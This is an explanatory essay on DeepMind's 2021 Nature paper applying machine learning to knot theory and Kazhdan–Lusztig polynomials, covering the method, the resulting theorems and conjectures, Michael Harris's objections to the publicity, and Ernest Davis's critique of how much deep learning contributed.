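# Michael Harris on DeepMind's 2021 Nature paper about guiding mathematical intuition with AI

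## What did the 2021 Nature paper do?

Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, writes *Silicon Reckoner*, a newsletter about computers and mathematics. His post "News flash: DeepMind and 'the beauty of pure mathematics'", which the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute (SMRI) dates to 3 December 2021, responded to a paper that *Nature* had published two days earlier. The post's title quotes a phrase from DeepMind's announcement, *Exploring the beauty of pure mathematics in novel ways* (2021).

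*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*, reported a collaboration between DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and three pure mathematicians: András Juhász and Marc Lackenby at Oxford, and Geordie Williamson at Sydney. The collaborators used machine learning to look for patterns in knot theory and in representation theory, which uses linear algebra to study symmetry. Two companion papers contain the proofs.

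### The method

The mathematician starts with a hunch about a family of objects. For each object z, one can compute two things, X(z) and Y(z). The hunch is that X determines Y, or at least constrains it, though nobody knows how.

So the team computes X and Y for many objects and trains a model to predict Y from X. This is supervised learning, in which training adjusts the model on examples with known answers until it can predict the answers for new ones. The models were neural networks. Williamson (2023), in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?*, describes the simplest kind as a chain of linear maps (with a shift added) alternating with a fixed non-linear function. The numbers in the linear maps start random, and training changes them in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the "loss", a measure of how far the predictions are from the known answers.

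The team then tests the model on examples held back from training. If the model predicts Y from X better than chance, X carries some information about Y, and the hunch is worth a mathematician's time. Davies and colleagues point out that failure doesn't rule out a connection, because the pattern may be too complicated for the model. A success is evidence only about the kind of object that the team sampled.

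At this point, any relation is encoded in the network as many thousands of numbers, from which mathematicians can't easily read a theorem. The paper therefore uses saliency (also called attribution), a measure of how much each input affects the prediction. Saliency is calculated from a derivative, so an input has high saliency if a tiny change in it changes the prediction a lot.

The paper's toy example is the convex polyhedron. X is the number of vertices, the number of edges, the volume and the surface area, and Y is the number of faces. Euler's formula gives faces = edges − vertices + 2. A model that had learned exactly this rule would have zero derivative with respect to volume and surface area, so someone who didn't know the formula would know to ignore those two and focus on vertices and edges. The mathematician must then write down a formula and prove it. If the formula fails on new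 data, the mathematician tries again with a better guess or a better dataset.

Mathematicians had been using computers to find patterns since the 1960s, a practice called experimental mathematics, which led to the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Davies and colleagues claimed to add models that can fit non-linear relations among many variables, or among objects such as graphs, and the saliency step for interpreting the fit. Each model trained within several hours on a machine with only one graphics processor.

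### Knots

In topology, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and two knots are the same if one can be deformed into the other without being cut. A knot invariant is a number or other quantity that stays the same under every such deformation.

The signature, σ, is an algebraic invariant. Every knot bounds some two-sided surface, possibly with handles. To compute σ, mathematicians choose independent loops on the surface, push a copy of each loop slightly off the surface, and count how many times each copy links each original loop. These counts fill a square matrix V. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of V + Vᵀ minus the number of negative ones. Different surfaces give different matrices but the same σ.

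Hyperbolic invariants come instead from the geometry of the space around the knot. For most knots, this space can be given a hyperbolic geometry (a non-Euclidean geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees) with finite total volume. By a theorem of Mostow's, there is only one such geometry, so any length or volume in it is a knot invariant. The region near the knot is called the cusp, and its boundary is a torus with a flat geometry. Cutting the torus open gives a parallelogram in the complex plane. One side, the longitudinal translation λ, runs along the knot and is by convention a positive real number. The other side, the meridional translation μ, goes once around the knot and is a complex number.

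Juhász and Lackenby suspected that a knot's hyperbolic invariants were related to its algebraic ones. The team computed invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings, from an existing census, and for about a million random diagrams with 80 crossings. They trained a small network, with three hidden layers of 300 units, to predict a knot's signature, treating each possible value as a separate class. Its inputs were 30 geometric invariants, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Becomes a Mathematical Collaborator* (2022). On knots held back from training, it gave the right signature 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance, and was never off by more than 2.

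The team measured the saliency of each input by averaging, over the dataset, the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to that input. The real part of μ, the imaginary part of μ, and λ had the highest saliency. A second network with only those three inputs did as well as the first.

*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), the companion paper on knots, gives two slightly different accounts of how this began. Its introduction credits machine learning with discovering a relation between σ and the real part of μ. Its section on data starts with scatter plots of one invariant against another, in which the same pair showed the strongest and most surprising correlation.

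Either way, the mathematicians then combined the three numbers into one, which they called the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ·Re(μ)/|μ|²

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. If you start on the meridian and travel at right angles to it across the torus until you hit the meridian again, you have gone one longitude minus s meridians, where s is the slope. It need not be a whole number, because you may return to the meridian at a different point from where you left. A straight-line model with the slope as its only input again reached 78%, so the slope contains all the information about the signature that the first network had extracted from the geometry.

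The figure-eight knot, which has the smallest volume of any hyperbolic knot, is the same as its mirror image. Reflection flips the sign of both σ and the slope, so for this knot each number equals its own negative and must be 0. The parallelogram is therefore a rectangle.

The twelve-crossing knot 12a52 is chiral, meaning that it differs from its mirror image. It has λ = 27.7228 and μ = −1.2838 + 0.5145i, so |μ|² is about 1.913 and the slope is 27.7228 × (−1.2838)/1.913, or about −18.6. Its signature is −8. Twice the signature is −16, which is close to the slope but off by about 2.6.

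That pattern, slope ≈ 2σ with some error, held across the data. The first conjecture was that the volume controls the error: there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁·vol(K) + c₂

Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but it is false. The team built a collection of nearly 36,000 braid knots to look for counterexamples, and found them among knots made from braids of a special form. The companion paper shows why the conjecture fails by adding q full twists to three strands of a hyperbolic knot that run in the same direction. Each twist shifts the slope by about −9 but 2σ by only about −8, so after q twists the gap between them is roughly q. The volume stays bounded however large q gets, so no linear function of the volume can bound the gap.

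The repair was to bring in the injectivity radius, inj(K). At each point outside the cusp, ask how large a ball fits there before it runs into itself; inj(K) is the smallest answer. Heavily twisted knots have very short closed curves in the space around them, and these make inj(K) small. The *Nature* paper lists it among the next most salient inputs after the first three, while Quanta Magazine puts its arrival down to Juhász and Lackenby's trained intuition. With it they could prove that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

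|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c·vol(K)·inj(K)⁻³

The proof uses no machine learning. It divides the space around the knot into at most a constant times vol·inj⁻³ tetrahedra and uses them to build a surface bounded by the knot. The surface may be one-sided, and it meets the cusp in a curve of slope n, where n is the even integer nearest to the knot's slope. A 1978 theorem of Gordon and Litherland computes the signature from any such surface. Here it gives 2σ = n + 2g, where g is the signature of a matrix associated with the surface. The number of tetrahedra limits the size of the matrix and therefore g, and n is within 1 of the knot's slope.

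This inequality had been proved by December 2021, and it bounds the error in estimating the signature from the slope. Quanta Magazine called it a formula for computing the signature, which is too strong, because the inequality doesn't give the exact signature from the slope. The stevedore knot, for example, has signature 0 and slope 1.8267. The companion paper also proves a second version, which corrects the slope for short closed geodesics that link the knot an odd number of times. With that correction, the error is at most linear in the volume.

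The data show that c must be at least 0.23392, and the team conjectured that 0.3 is enough. They also conjectured that for random knots the gap almost always grows no faster than the square root of the volume.

Mathematicians already knew that a knot's signature limits how simple a surface the knot can bound in a four-dimensional ball. The theorem's inequality shows that the slope limits this too. Davies and colleagues believed this was the first information of that kind to come from hyperbolic geometry.

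### Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials

The second project concerned permutations, such as the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. The length of an ordering is the number of pairs in which the larger number comes first, so 123 has length 0, 213 and 132 have length 1, 231 and 312 have length 2, and 321 has length 3. The Bruhat graph of S₃, the group of permutations of three objects, has a dot for each ordering and an arrow between two dots whenever swapping two numbers turns one ordering into the other. Each arrow points from the longer ordering to the shorter. The graph has nine arrows, including one directly from 321 to 123, which differ by swapping 1 and 3.

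If a path of arrows leads from y down to x, then x ≤ y in the Bruhat order. The Bruhat interval [x, y] consists of every permutation on a path from y down to x, along with the arrows between them. The interval from 213 to 321 is a diamond, with 321 at the top, 231 and 312 in the middle and 213 at the bottom.

Each such pair x ≤ y has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial P in a variable q, with whole-number coefficients. In several important cases in representation theory, these polynomials describe the structure of the irreducible representations, the building blocks of all the others. The polynomials are defined recursively, so computing one may require any of those computed earlier. This is tedious by hand but easy for a computer with enough memory.

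In S₃ they all equal 1. In general, P = 1 exactly when every dot in the interval touches the same number of arrows, as in the diamond, where each dot touches two. The first intervals that fail this test are in S₄. One of them, from 1324 to 3412, has ten permutations: one at the bottom, four above it, four above those, and one at the top. The top and bottom dots touch four arrows each, the other eight touch three, and the polynomial is 1 + q. The interval from 2143 to 4231 has the same graph and the same polynomial. Both examples contradict the *Nature* paper's Methods section, which puts the first non-trivial polynomial in S₅.

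In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the graph always determines the polynomial, even without the labels on its dots. This is known as the combinatorial invariance conjecture. Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2021) note in the second companion paper, *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, that mathematicians had proved the conjecture in special cases, such as intervals that start at the identity permutation.

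The conjecture is that a function exists, but it doesn't specify the function, so it suits the method well. The team prepared 24,322 different graphs from S₉ and trained on 80% of them. They used a graph neural network, which works directly on dots and arrows. Each dot starts with two numbers, its counts of incoming and outgoing arrows, and updates its values using its neighbours' values in each of four rounds. The graphs were unlabelled. The network predicted each coefficient of the polynomial separately, with what the paper calls reasonable accuracy, and it did much better when the team gave it a part of the graph that earlier mathematical work had suggested.

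In the saliency analysis, the team marked the dots with the largest derivatives and looked up which swaps the arrows among them stood for. Among these arrows, swaps of neighbouring numbers, such as 4 and 5, were rarer than in the data as a whole, and swaps involving the smallest or largest number were more common. The effect appeared in predictions of the higher coefficients, those of q³ and q⁴, and persisted over ten retrainings. At first nobody could explain it. Williamson told Quanta Magazine that he "kind of stared at these for a few months". He came up with about ten formulas, and DeepMind's researchers quickly found counterexamples to the first several. In his lecture slides, *Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?*, Williamson (2026) writes that the training took about two weeks, the gradients two months and the formula seven months.

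He found a way to split an interval in two, which the small interval from 1324 to 3412 illustrates. One part consists of the permutations that, like 1324, have the 1 in first place: 1324, 1342, 1423 and 1432. Deleting the 1 from each and renumbering gives 213, 231, 312 and 321, which is the diamond from S₃ again. Two arrows come into 1324 from outside this part, one from 2314 and one from 3124. Each swaps the 1 with another number, so both are of the kind that the saliency analysis had highlighted. Together with 3214, which sits above both 2314 and 3124, they form a square, or two-dimensional hypercube. Larger intervals give higher-dimensional cubes. A hypercube decomposition is any lower part of an interval that meets two conditions. If it contains two touching arrows of a diamond, it must contain the whole diamond, and the arrows coming into each of its dots from outside must span cubes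 in this way.

The formula uses a disguised version of P. Let d be the difference in length between y and x, and put

∂P = (P(q) − qᵈ·P(1/q))/(1 − q)

For our interval d = 3 and P = 1 + q, which gives ∂P = 1 + 2q + q². The formula then reads

∂P = inductive piece + hypercube piece

The inductive piece comes from smaller intervals inside the chosen part. Here only the diamond contributes, with P = 1 and d = 2, so the piece is (1 − q²)/(1 − q) = 1 + q. The hypercube piece is a sum over the non-empty sets of incoming arrows. Each single arrow contributes 1 and the pair contributes q − 1, for a total of 1 + q. The rule then replaces q by 1/q and multiplies by q², which gives q + q². The two pieces add up to the expected 1 + 2q + q². Multiplying this sum by 1 − q and keeping only the terms of degree at most (d − 1)/2 = 1 gives P = 1 + q.

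By December 2021, Blundell and colleagues had proved that the formula holds for every interval in every symmetric group if one splits the interval as above, by the position of the smallest number. Their proof uses the geometry of Schubert varieties. The theorem does not settle combinatorial invariance, because finding the position of the smallest number requires the labels, which cannot be used under the conjecture.

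But the definition of a hypercube decomposition does not involve labels, and an interval may have many such decompositions. Every decomposition tested gave the right polynomial. The tests covered all of the roughly 3 million intervals in the symmetric groups up to S₇, plus a sample from S₈ and S₉. The *Nature* paper puts that sample at more than 130,000 different graphs, while the companion paper puts it at over a million. The authors conjectured that every decomposition gives the right polynomial, which would imply combinatorial invariance for symmetric groups, since every interval in them has at least one. The proposal is limited to symmetric groups because one interval in the symmetry group of the icosahedron has no hypercube decomposition.

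On this side, the paper had a proved formula that needs labels and a well-tested conjecture that the labels are unnecessary. Combinatorial invariance itself was still open. In *Enter the centaur*, an article on a talk by Williamson, Thomas (2026) wrongly states that the mathematicians formally proved the conjecture in the 2021 work. A preprint that OpenAI released under the conjecture's name dates from 2026, and *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (2026) cites it.

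## What did Harris take the paper to show, and what did he object to?

Harris thought the method might be useful to him, but he had reservations about the collaboration and would not work with Google. The evidence for this is limited to his post's title, its date, and a passage about the collaboration that he wrote early in 2022. It doesn't show how he argued in the post or which sentences of DeepMind's announcement he objected to.

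Harris's title shows that he had the publicity in mind as well as the research. He put DeepMind's phrase "the beauty of pure mathematics" in quotation marks after the words "News flash", which sounds sarcastic, though a title alone is weak evidence of his tone.

### What Harris wrote afterwards

The later passage is in *Replies to my fan mail*, from Harris's newsletter Silicon Reckoner. He was answering users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, who had been arguing about the newsletter on their forum. He mentioned the *Nature* paper in passing, recalling that his first thought on reading it was that he would be "perfectly happy" to complete one project with the help of deep learning.

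The project he named was about discrete series representations, a family of infinite-dimensional representations of certain continuous groups of symmetries. If you keep only some of the symmetries, such a representation may break up into smaller ones, and Harris wanted an explicit description of how this happens. He didn't explain why deep learning would suit the problem, but perhaps it was because one can work out many cases without knowing the general rule, as with the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials.

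Harris could imagine using the research as a tool on a real problem in his own field, but he didn't expect to enjoy it much. Later in the essay, he guessed that finishing the job of programming a computer to solve a specific problem would be about as satisfying as weeding his garden or changing a light bulb.

A colleague's non-disclosure agreement put Harris off. He had heard indirectly that the colleague agreed with what he had written about the DeepMind collaboration but couldn't say so, because the agreement was with "a prominent Silicon Valley company". The colleague had "reservations", so presumably Harris had expressed some too. Harris wrote that this sort of thing "rules out any interaction on my part with Google or its ...".

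This is a second-hand story about one person and one company, both unnamed. It isn't evidence that Williamson, Juhász or Lackenby signed anything limiting what they could say. But Harris's worry doesn't depend on the details of the case. If mathematicians who work with technology companies can't criticise those companies' projects, the public will hear mostly praise from the people who know the projects best.

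Harris had seen secrecy distort a debate before. After Edward Snowden's revelations, he and Allyn Jackson tried to organise an exchange in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* about mathematicians' relations with the National Security Agency, but found almost nobody independent who would defend the agency. They heard that mathematicians who had worked there couldn't publish anything about it without the agency's approval, and that those who might have been sympathetic didn't want to go through the process. The agreement in Silicon Valley, by contrast, silenced a critic.

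Harris also told the Lean users that his newsletter was, "as usual", about the rhetoric surrounding the mechanization of mathematics (his name for the project of handing mathematical work to machines), not about them. He didn't dispute the experience of people working on mechanization, but he said he was concerned about the power accumulating in the hands of those who invest the most in promoting AI.

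Harris distrusted the press before the DeepMind paper appeared. Stephen Ornes had interviewed him for a *Quanta* article about automated reasoning, and Harris agreed to be quoted if the article included his sentence saying that pure mathematicians prize their work for an understanding whose worth does not depend on "the logic of the market". By Harris's account, the sentence was in the last draft he saw, but *Quanta* replaced it with a remark from a roundtable discussion, which he thought vacuous out of context. *Quanta* then rejected a column he had built around the sentence. He suspected that the column didn't suit the magazine's preferred story, which combined a love of novelty with, at best, mild criticism of Big Tech. This is only Harris's side of the dispute, but it helps explain why he started the newsletter when he did, since he wanted an outlet for a draft of that column.

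### DeepMind's announcement

DeepMind began its announcement with Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who found remarkable patterns in numbers and said they often came to him in dreams. The announcement moved from Ramanujan's intuition to recent AI breakthroughs "in areas involving deep human intuition", and then to the new results. It also quoted Marcus du Sautoy, Oxford's professor for the public understanding of science, who said it felt like Galileo picking up a telescope and seeing things in the universe of data that nobody had detected before.

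The comparison with a telescope fits some of the work, since the saliency analysis drew attention to features of Bruhat intervals that nobody had thought to look at. But Galileo could see Jupiter's moons as soon as he pointed the telescope at them, while Williamson spent months looking at the highlighted arrows and several more finding a formula. In the knot theory work, according to one of the companion paper's two accounts, a plain scatter plot had already shown the key correlation. That makes it harder to accept DeepMind's suggestion that mathematicians might never have made such discoveries without machine learning.

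DeepMind's announcement wrongly said that, together with the Oxford mathematicians, it had been "able to prove the exact nature of the relationship" between the signature and the geometry of a knot. The mathematicians had proved an inequality, which leaves the exact relationship open.

DeepMind described the other project more carefully. Early in the announcement, it mentioned "a new formula for a conjecture", which a reader could easily take for a solution. But it later explained, correctly, that Williamson had conjectured an algorithm that *would* solve the combinatorial invariance conjecture, and that the team had checked the algorithm on more than 3 million examples.

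DeepMind also called the results "the first significant mathematical discoveries made with machine learning" and attributed this judgement to the "top mathematicians who reviewed the work", without naming them. The claim is narrower than it sounds, since DeepMind acknowledged in the same announcement that experimental mathematics had already led to well-known conjectures. Whether it is true depends on what counts as significant and what counts as machine learning.

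### The universities' press releases

The University of Sydney's *Mathematicians use DeepMind AI to create new methods in problem-solving* (2021) appeared the next day. According to its subheading, machine learning had suggested "new proofs" for the first time, but it had only helped mathematicians find statements, which they then proved by other means.

The university also repeated a point from DeepMind but changed its meaning. DeepMind had written that, even with computers generating the data, finding patterns in it still relied mainly on mathematicians. The university wrote much the same about mathematicians' intuition, then added, "That has now changed." Judging by the two projects, it had changed only partly, because the networks detected that a pattern existed and indicated where to look, while the mathematicians worked out what it was.

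Williamson overstated the novelty in the release, or at least spoke loosely, when he said that this was the first time "we" had used computers to help formulate conjectures. That may be true of him and his collaborators, but not of mathematicians in general. Andrew Granville, a number theorist in Montreal, listed several earlier cases, including the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, in Silicon Reckoner's *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* (2022).

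The network predicted the signature, and people turned its predictions into a conjecture. Their first conjecture was false, and they had to repair it before they could prove it. The University of Oxford's *Machine learning helps mathematicians make new connections* oversimplifies this when it says that the AI suggested connections and the mathematicians were then able to "prove the conjecture suggested by the AI".

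Both universities reported that the work had brought Williamson "close to proving" a conjecture that had been open for 40 years. It's hard to say what "close" means here. The formula that he and his colleagues had proved still needed the labels on a Bruhat interval, and the conjecture is that the labels are unnecessary. The essential step therefore remained, and nobody could have known in December 2021 how long it would take.

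The Oxford mathematicians made more modest claims than the press offices. Lackenby told the University of Sydney that machine learning could be "a genuinely useful tool". Juhász said that it could uncover interesting and provable conjectures "when guided by mathematical intuition", provided there was plenty of data or the objects were too large for classical methods. The *Nature* paper's title describes AI as guiding human intuition, whereas Juhász described intuition as guiding the machine learning. Both descriptions fit, since the mathematicians chose what to feed the network and then used its results to decide which inputs to think about.

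The University of Sydney ended its release with a declaration that DeepMind had funded the research.

### The headlines, before and after Harris's post

By the afternoon of 3 December, the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2021) was reporting widespread coverage in print, online and on social media, and it put the word "story" in quotation marks. The paper was also on the cover of *Nature*.

The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute kept a dated list of the coverage, which shows what had appeared by the day of Harris's post. Several early headlines were fair. *Nature*'s news section ran "DeepMind's AI helps untangle the mathematics of knots" on 1 December, and *The Times* wrote the next day that the software "helps mathematicians pinpoint patterns". VentureBeat cautiously presented the discoveries as DeepMind's claim.

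Other headlines from 2 December were much worse. The *Independent*'s was "Scientists make huge breakthrough to give AI mathematical capabilities never seen before". Nobody had given AI a new mathematical capability, since predicting a whole number from a list of measurements, as the knot network did, is an ordinary task for a neural network. The mathematicians' use of the result was the unusual part. The news agency IANS announced that DeepMind and mathematicians had used AI "To Solve The Knot Problem", but there was no such problem. Mathematicians had long suspected that the geometry and algebra of knots were related, but nobody had asked about this particular relation before the team found it.

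Harris could have seen any of these, but nothing shows which he read. He can't have been responding to later articles, such as SingularityHub's 7 December report that DeepMind's AI had "Helped Crack Two Mathematical Puzzles That Stumped Humans for Decades". That report was wrong about both puzzles, because the relation between the slope and the signature was new and combinatorial invariance was still open.

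Live Science published *DeepMind cracks 'knot' conjecture that bedeviled mathematicians for decades* on the same day. The headline mixes up the two projects, combining the age of the representation theory conjecture with the subject of knot theory, and reports a solution that neither project had produced. The article itself is more accurate. According to its opening sentence, DeepMind got "closer" to proving an old conjecture and revealed a new one about knots, and the article later places the old conjecture in representation theory.

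The article has its own mistakes, though, and not all of them flatter DeepMind. Live Science described the link between the two kinds of knot invariant as a new conjecture, although the mathematicians had already proved a theorem about it. It also called DeepMind an "AI program" that the researchers had to set on a useful path. DeepMind is a company, and the models in the two projects were separate networks, built and trained for the purpose. A reader would picture one machine working on knots and then on permutations. Alex Davies, the paper's lead author, exaggerated when he told the reporter that the models could predict the polynomials "very accurately" from the graphs. He and his colleagues had claimed only reasonable accuracy in the paper.

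### The values behind Harris's response

Harris set out the purpose of *Silicon Reckoner*, which he calls an "opinionated newsletter", in his first post, in 2021. He argued that mathematicians who write about mechanization nearly always present it as a way to make mathematics better at achieving its goals, but that mechanization also changes those goals. In his view, if the changes are as radical as its promoters expect, the word "mathematics" will mean something different afterward, so it makes no sense to ask whether mathematics has become "better". One can still judge whether the change is good, but not by mathematical standards alone.

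In the same Silicon Reckoner post, Harris promised not to predict whether machines would take over and not to declare that anything "is not mathematics". He had no problem with the belief that mechanization was *a* part of the future of mathematics, but the step from there to the belief that it was *the* future troubled him.

In "The Central Dogma of Mathematical Formalism", another essay from the newsletter's first year, Harris explained more of what he valued. The dogma is that a proof is a sequence of formulas in a symbolic language, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, had written that if you have formalized your proof in a language such as Lean, "then you've definitely got a proof". Harris didn't dispute this, but he disliked thinking of a proof as an object that one gets. He preferred to think of it as a social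 process. He saw Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, as the start of an open-ended conversation among mathematicians.

He was also inclined to say that "the goal of mathematics is to convert rigorous proofs to heuristics". He used "heuristic" to mean a rough principle from which a mathematician can judge what to expect. Heuristics help people find new proofs, which lead to new heuristics.

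His example in Silicon Reckoner was a fright he had had a few weeks earlier. Near the end of a long new preprint, he read that something contradicted his own Theorem 2.5.6, which he had published more than 30 years before. He looked up his old paper and could no longer follow it. Then he noticed that one claim in the preprint couldn't be right, because it let a certain parameter grow without limit, and a basic principle of the subject is that this parameter stays within bounds. He had started writing to one of the preprint's authors when he realised that they already knew this. They were giving a proof by contradiction, and the contradiction was with his theorem. He had relied on the principle to follow the argument, without checking either proof line by line.

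The essay is about formal proof, so applying it to the *Nature* paper takes some care. By Harris's standard, the paper arguably does rather well. Its networks supplied hints, and people argued over them for months before they proved anything. That is closer to his idea of mathematics than a proof that only a computer has checked. But a saliency score doesn't explain the hint it gives. Harris trusted his principle about the parameter because he understood why it was true, while Williamson had no such grounds for trusting the arrows the network picked out.

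The essay bears most directly on DeepMind when it discusses money. Harris borrowed the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between the internal goods of a practice, which people can obtain only by taking part in it, and external goods such as funding and institutes. Mathematics needs both, but Harris warned that a sudden influx of external goods can "forcefully nudge" the discipline towards somebody else's idea of what it should be. He had in mind Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had endowed a centre for formal mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University. At its opening, Hoskinson looked forward to "a completely new language of mathematics" and to changes in journals and peer review. Harris expected human creativity to undermine any such plan eventually.

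DeepMind's project was far smaller than Hoskinson's and did not propose to reform mathematics, but there is a resemblance. Live Science reported that Davies and his colleagues at DeepMind worked with the mathematicians to determine which problems AI might be useful for. Starting from the tool favours problems with large datasets and quantities that a computer can calculate. Here the choice did no obvious harm, because experts had cared about both subjects for decades. If most of the money in mathematics depended on starting from the tool, it would considerably change what people work on.

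### Is the publicity a separate matter?

A defender of the paper can reply that none of this counts against the research. Davies and colleagues claimed, starting with their title, to guide human intuition, not to replace it. The theorems are correct regardless of what the *Independent* wrote about them. In an article republished by The Next Web (2021), Williamson described the aim as finding out whether DeepMind's programs could help with the creative or intuitive side of research. In the abstract of *Combinatorial Invariance*, a later Institute for Advanced Study talk, he called the extraction of new mathematics from the models "by far the trickiest part". Some of the journalism was good too. Although Harris complained about Quanta Magazine, it reported in February 2022 that the models had detected connections and that Juhász and Lackenby had then elaborated them.

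This is a convincing defence of the mathematicians, and Harris said he objected to the rhetoric anyway. It works less well for DeepMind, which published the announcement under its own name, including the sentence about the "exact nature" of the relationship, and whose employees co-wrote the paper. Not everyone agrees that the exaggeration was confined to the publicity. Within a week of Harris's post, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) that the paper itself overstated the role of deep learning.

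Harris also had a reason to take publicity itself seriously. He had warned in his first post that unless mathematicians could explain why human mathematics is worth having, the people who decide such things would declare his profession obsolete. Those people are more likely to read headlines than proofs. At the Fields Medal Symposium in October 2022, he contrasted the view of mathematics as "a complex way of life" with the view of it as a producer of theorems for a hypothetical market. Announcements of breakthroughs encourage the market view because they present the theorem as the product and leave out most of what the mathematicians learned on the way. Williamson, who spoke at the same symposium, later wrote in the newsletter that he enjoyed reading it and took one of its main points to be that mathematicians should ask what they want to happen as well as what will happen.

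## Did deep learning guide the mathematicians' intuition?

The title of the *Nature* paper includes the phrase "guiding human intuition". A tool could guide intuition by showing that a pattern exists, by showing where to look for an explanation, or by supplying the idea that explains it, and these are very different amounts of help.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who reviewed the paper that December, thought the phrase was misleading. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, he argued that the team had overstated how new and significant its use of deep learning (the training of neural networks with several layers) was, and that the press had overstated it wildly. He didn't dispute the theorems, and he assumed the team had described its use of deep learning accurately. He also warned that he wasn't an expert in machine learning and knew almost nothing about representation theory.

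Davis pointed out that everyone on the project, including the mathematicians, had an interest in playing up the AI, because the two results were famous for the AI's involvement rather than for their merits as pure mathematics. A gardener who praises a hedge trimmer has no such incentive. The incentive doesn't show that anyone exaggerated the AI's role, but it's a good reason to go through the projects step by step.

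### Could ordinary statistics have found the knot relation?

Davis divided the knot project into 11 steps, from the choice of geometric invariants to the proof of the final inequality. By his count, machine learning contributed only to the accuracy test, in which the network was right 78% of the time, and to the cut to three inputs. The network showed that three numbers were enough to predict the signature fairly well, but it didn't provide the form of the relation. He thought the software for computing the invariants, which isn't AI, was almost certainly more sophisticated than the network.

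Davis also thought a neural network was an odd choice. Deep learning does best on things like images, where there are thousands of inputs and no small group of them determines the answer. This problem had about a dozen inputs, only three of which mattered, a simple relation, and millions of examples. He would have used conventional statistics or a support vector machine, an older method that looks for a boundary between classes.

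Whether ordinary statistics would have worked depends on the method. Reflecting a knot reverses the signs of its signature and of Re(μ), but leaves λ and the size of Im(μ) unchanged. So in a collection that includes the mirror image of each of its knots, the correlation between the signature and λ is exactly zero, even though λ is part of the slope. A table of correlations could therefore reveal Re(μ) but miss the other two. A support vector machine that allows curved boundaries wouldn't have this problem. A geometer who had noticed Re(μ) might also have tried the other two anyway, since all three describe the same parallelogram.

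Later researchers did get the same accuracy from much smaller models. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a network that has a trainable curve, not just a trainable weight, on each connection and adds up the results. A small network of this kind is easier to read because a person can plot its curves. Theirs had 17 inputs, one hidden unit and 14 outputs, one for each value of the signature, so it had only 31 curves. It predicted the signature correctly 81.6% of the time.

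Liu and colleagues put DeepMind's network at about 300,000 parameters. Davis's figure of 200,000 is closer, since three hidden layers of 300 units, with 17 inputs and 14 outputs, come to about 190,000. Liu and colleagues also reported that an ordinary network with 60 parameters reached 80%.

The single hidden unit is more interesting than the few extra points of accuracy. Everything the model uses about a knot's geometry has to pass through that unit as one number. So one well-chosen number contains nearly all the useful information, as the mathematicians had found when they replaced the inputs with the slope.

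*CVKAN* (2025) tested a variant that works directly with complex numbers on about 240,000 of the knots. The meridional and longitudinal translations were again the most relevant inputs, and cutting the 15 inputs to three reduced accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points. The 2021 team's choice of inputs was therefore not specific to its network.

All this supports Davis's view that the problem didn't need a big network. But these small models were still neural networks, and the people who built them already knew there was a simple relation to find. The 2021 team didn't know how complicated the relation would be, so it was reasonable to start with a flexible model, especially one that trains in a few hours.

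Juhász and Lackenby say they hadn't expected the link between geometry and algebra to involve the signature, and that the model's accuracy persuaded them there was a pattern worth pursuing. A method that needed less computation might have persuaded them too, and the companion paper's other account suggests that one did, because there the surprise came from a scatter plot.

### Why Davis rated the other result more highly

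Davis found six steps in the work on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, and he gave deep learning much more credit here. Some of the graphs had 9! = 362,880 dots, and the relation between graph and polynomial was complicated. He said his point about ordinary statistics didn't apply. The saliency analysis also drew attention to arrows that swap the smallest or largest number, which the mathematicians hadn't anticipated. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* he called this an original and interesting application, though he was unsure of its larger significance.

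Davis still had reservations. The team had designed the network around known ways of computing the polynomials from labelled intervals. With the full graph as input, its accuracy ranged from 63% to 98%, depending on the coefficient, and with a smaller graph suggested by earlier mathematics, it ranged from 95.6% to 99%. Davis put the new error rate at about one-fortieth of the old one. That can only be right for the coefficient that improved most, since the worst error rate fell about eightfold, from 37% to 4.4%. Either way, the large gain came from something mathematicians already knew. Davis wanted to know how many other inputs the team had tried, because if there were only a few, the network hadn't saved much searching.

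Davis had often complained that it was hard to build expert knowledge into deep learning, and he admitted that this project was evidence against that view. It was also evidence against enthusiasts who think that a network needs only raw data.

The saliency hint was crude, but it deserves more credit than Davis gave it because it suggested what kind of formula to look for. Mathematicians traditionally compute these polynomials by induction on length, working up from shorter permutations to longer ones. The highlighted arrows pointed to a different induction, which removes the smallest number to go from permutations of n objects to permutations of n − 1. Williamson's formula uses this second kind of induction.

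### What counts as intuition?

Davis's last objection was to the word "intuition." To him, a mathematical idea is intuitive if it makes sense or seems right without explicit calculation, usually because one can tie it to something familiar such as space or motion. Teachers work hard to give students this intuition with diagrams and examples, and none does it by reporting that a pattern holds in some percentage of millions of cases, mostly on the basis of certain features. According to Davis, the mathematicians got only that kind of report from the network.

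Harris is right that a saliency score isn't understanding. But people also use "intuition" to mean a hunch about what to try next, and a measurement can guide a hunch without explaining anything. A geologist's intuition about where to drill can improve after a survey. The title is defensible in this weaker sense, though many readers will have taken "intuition" to mean understanding.

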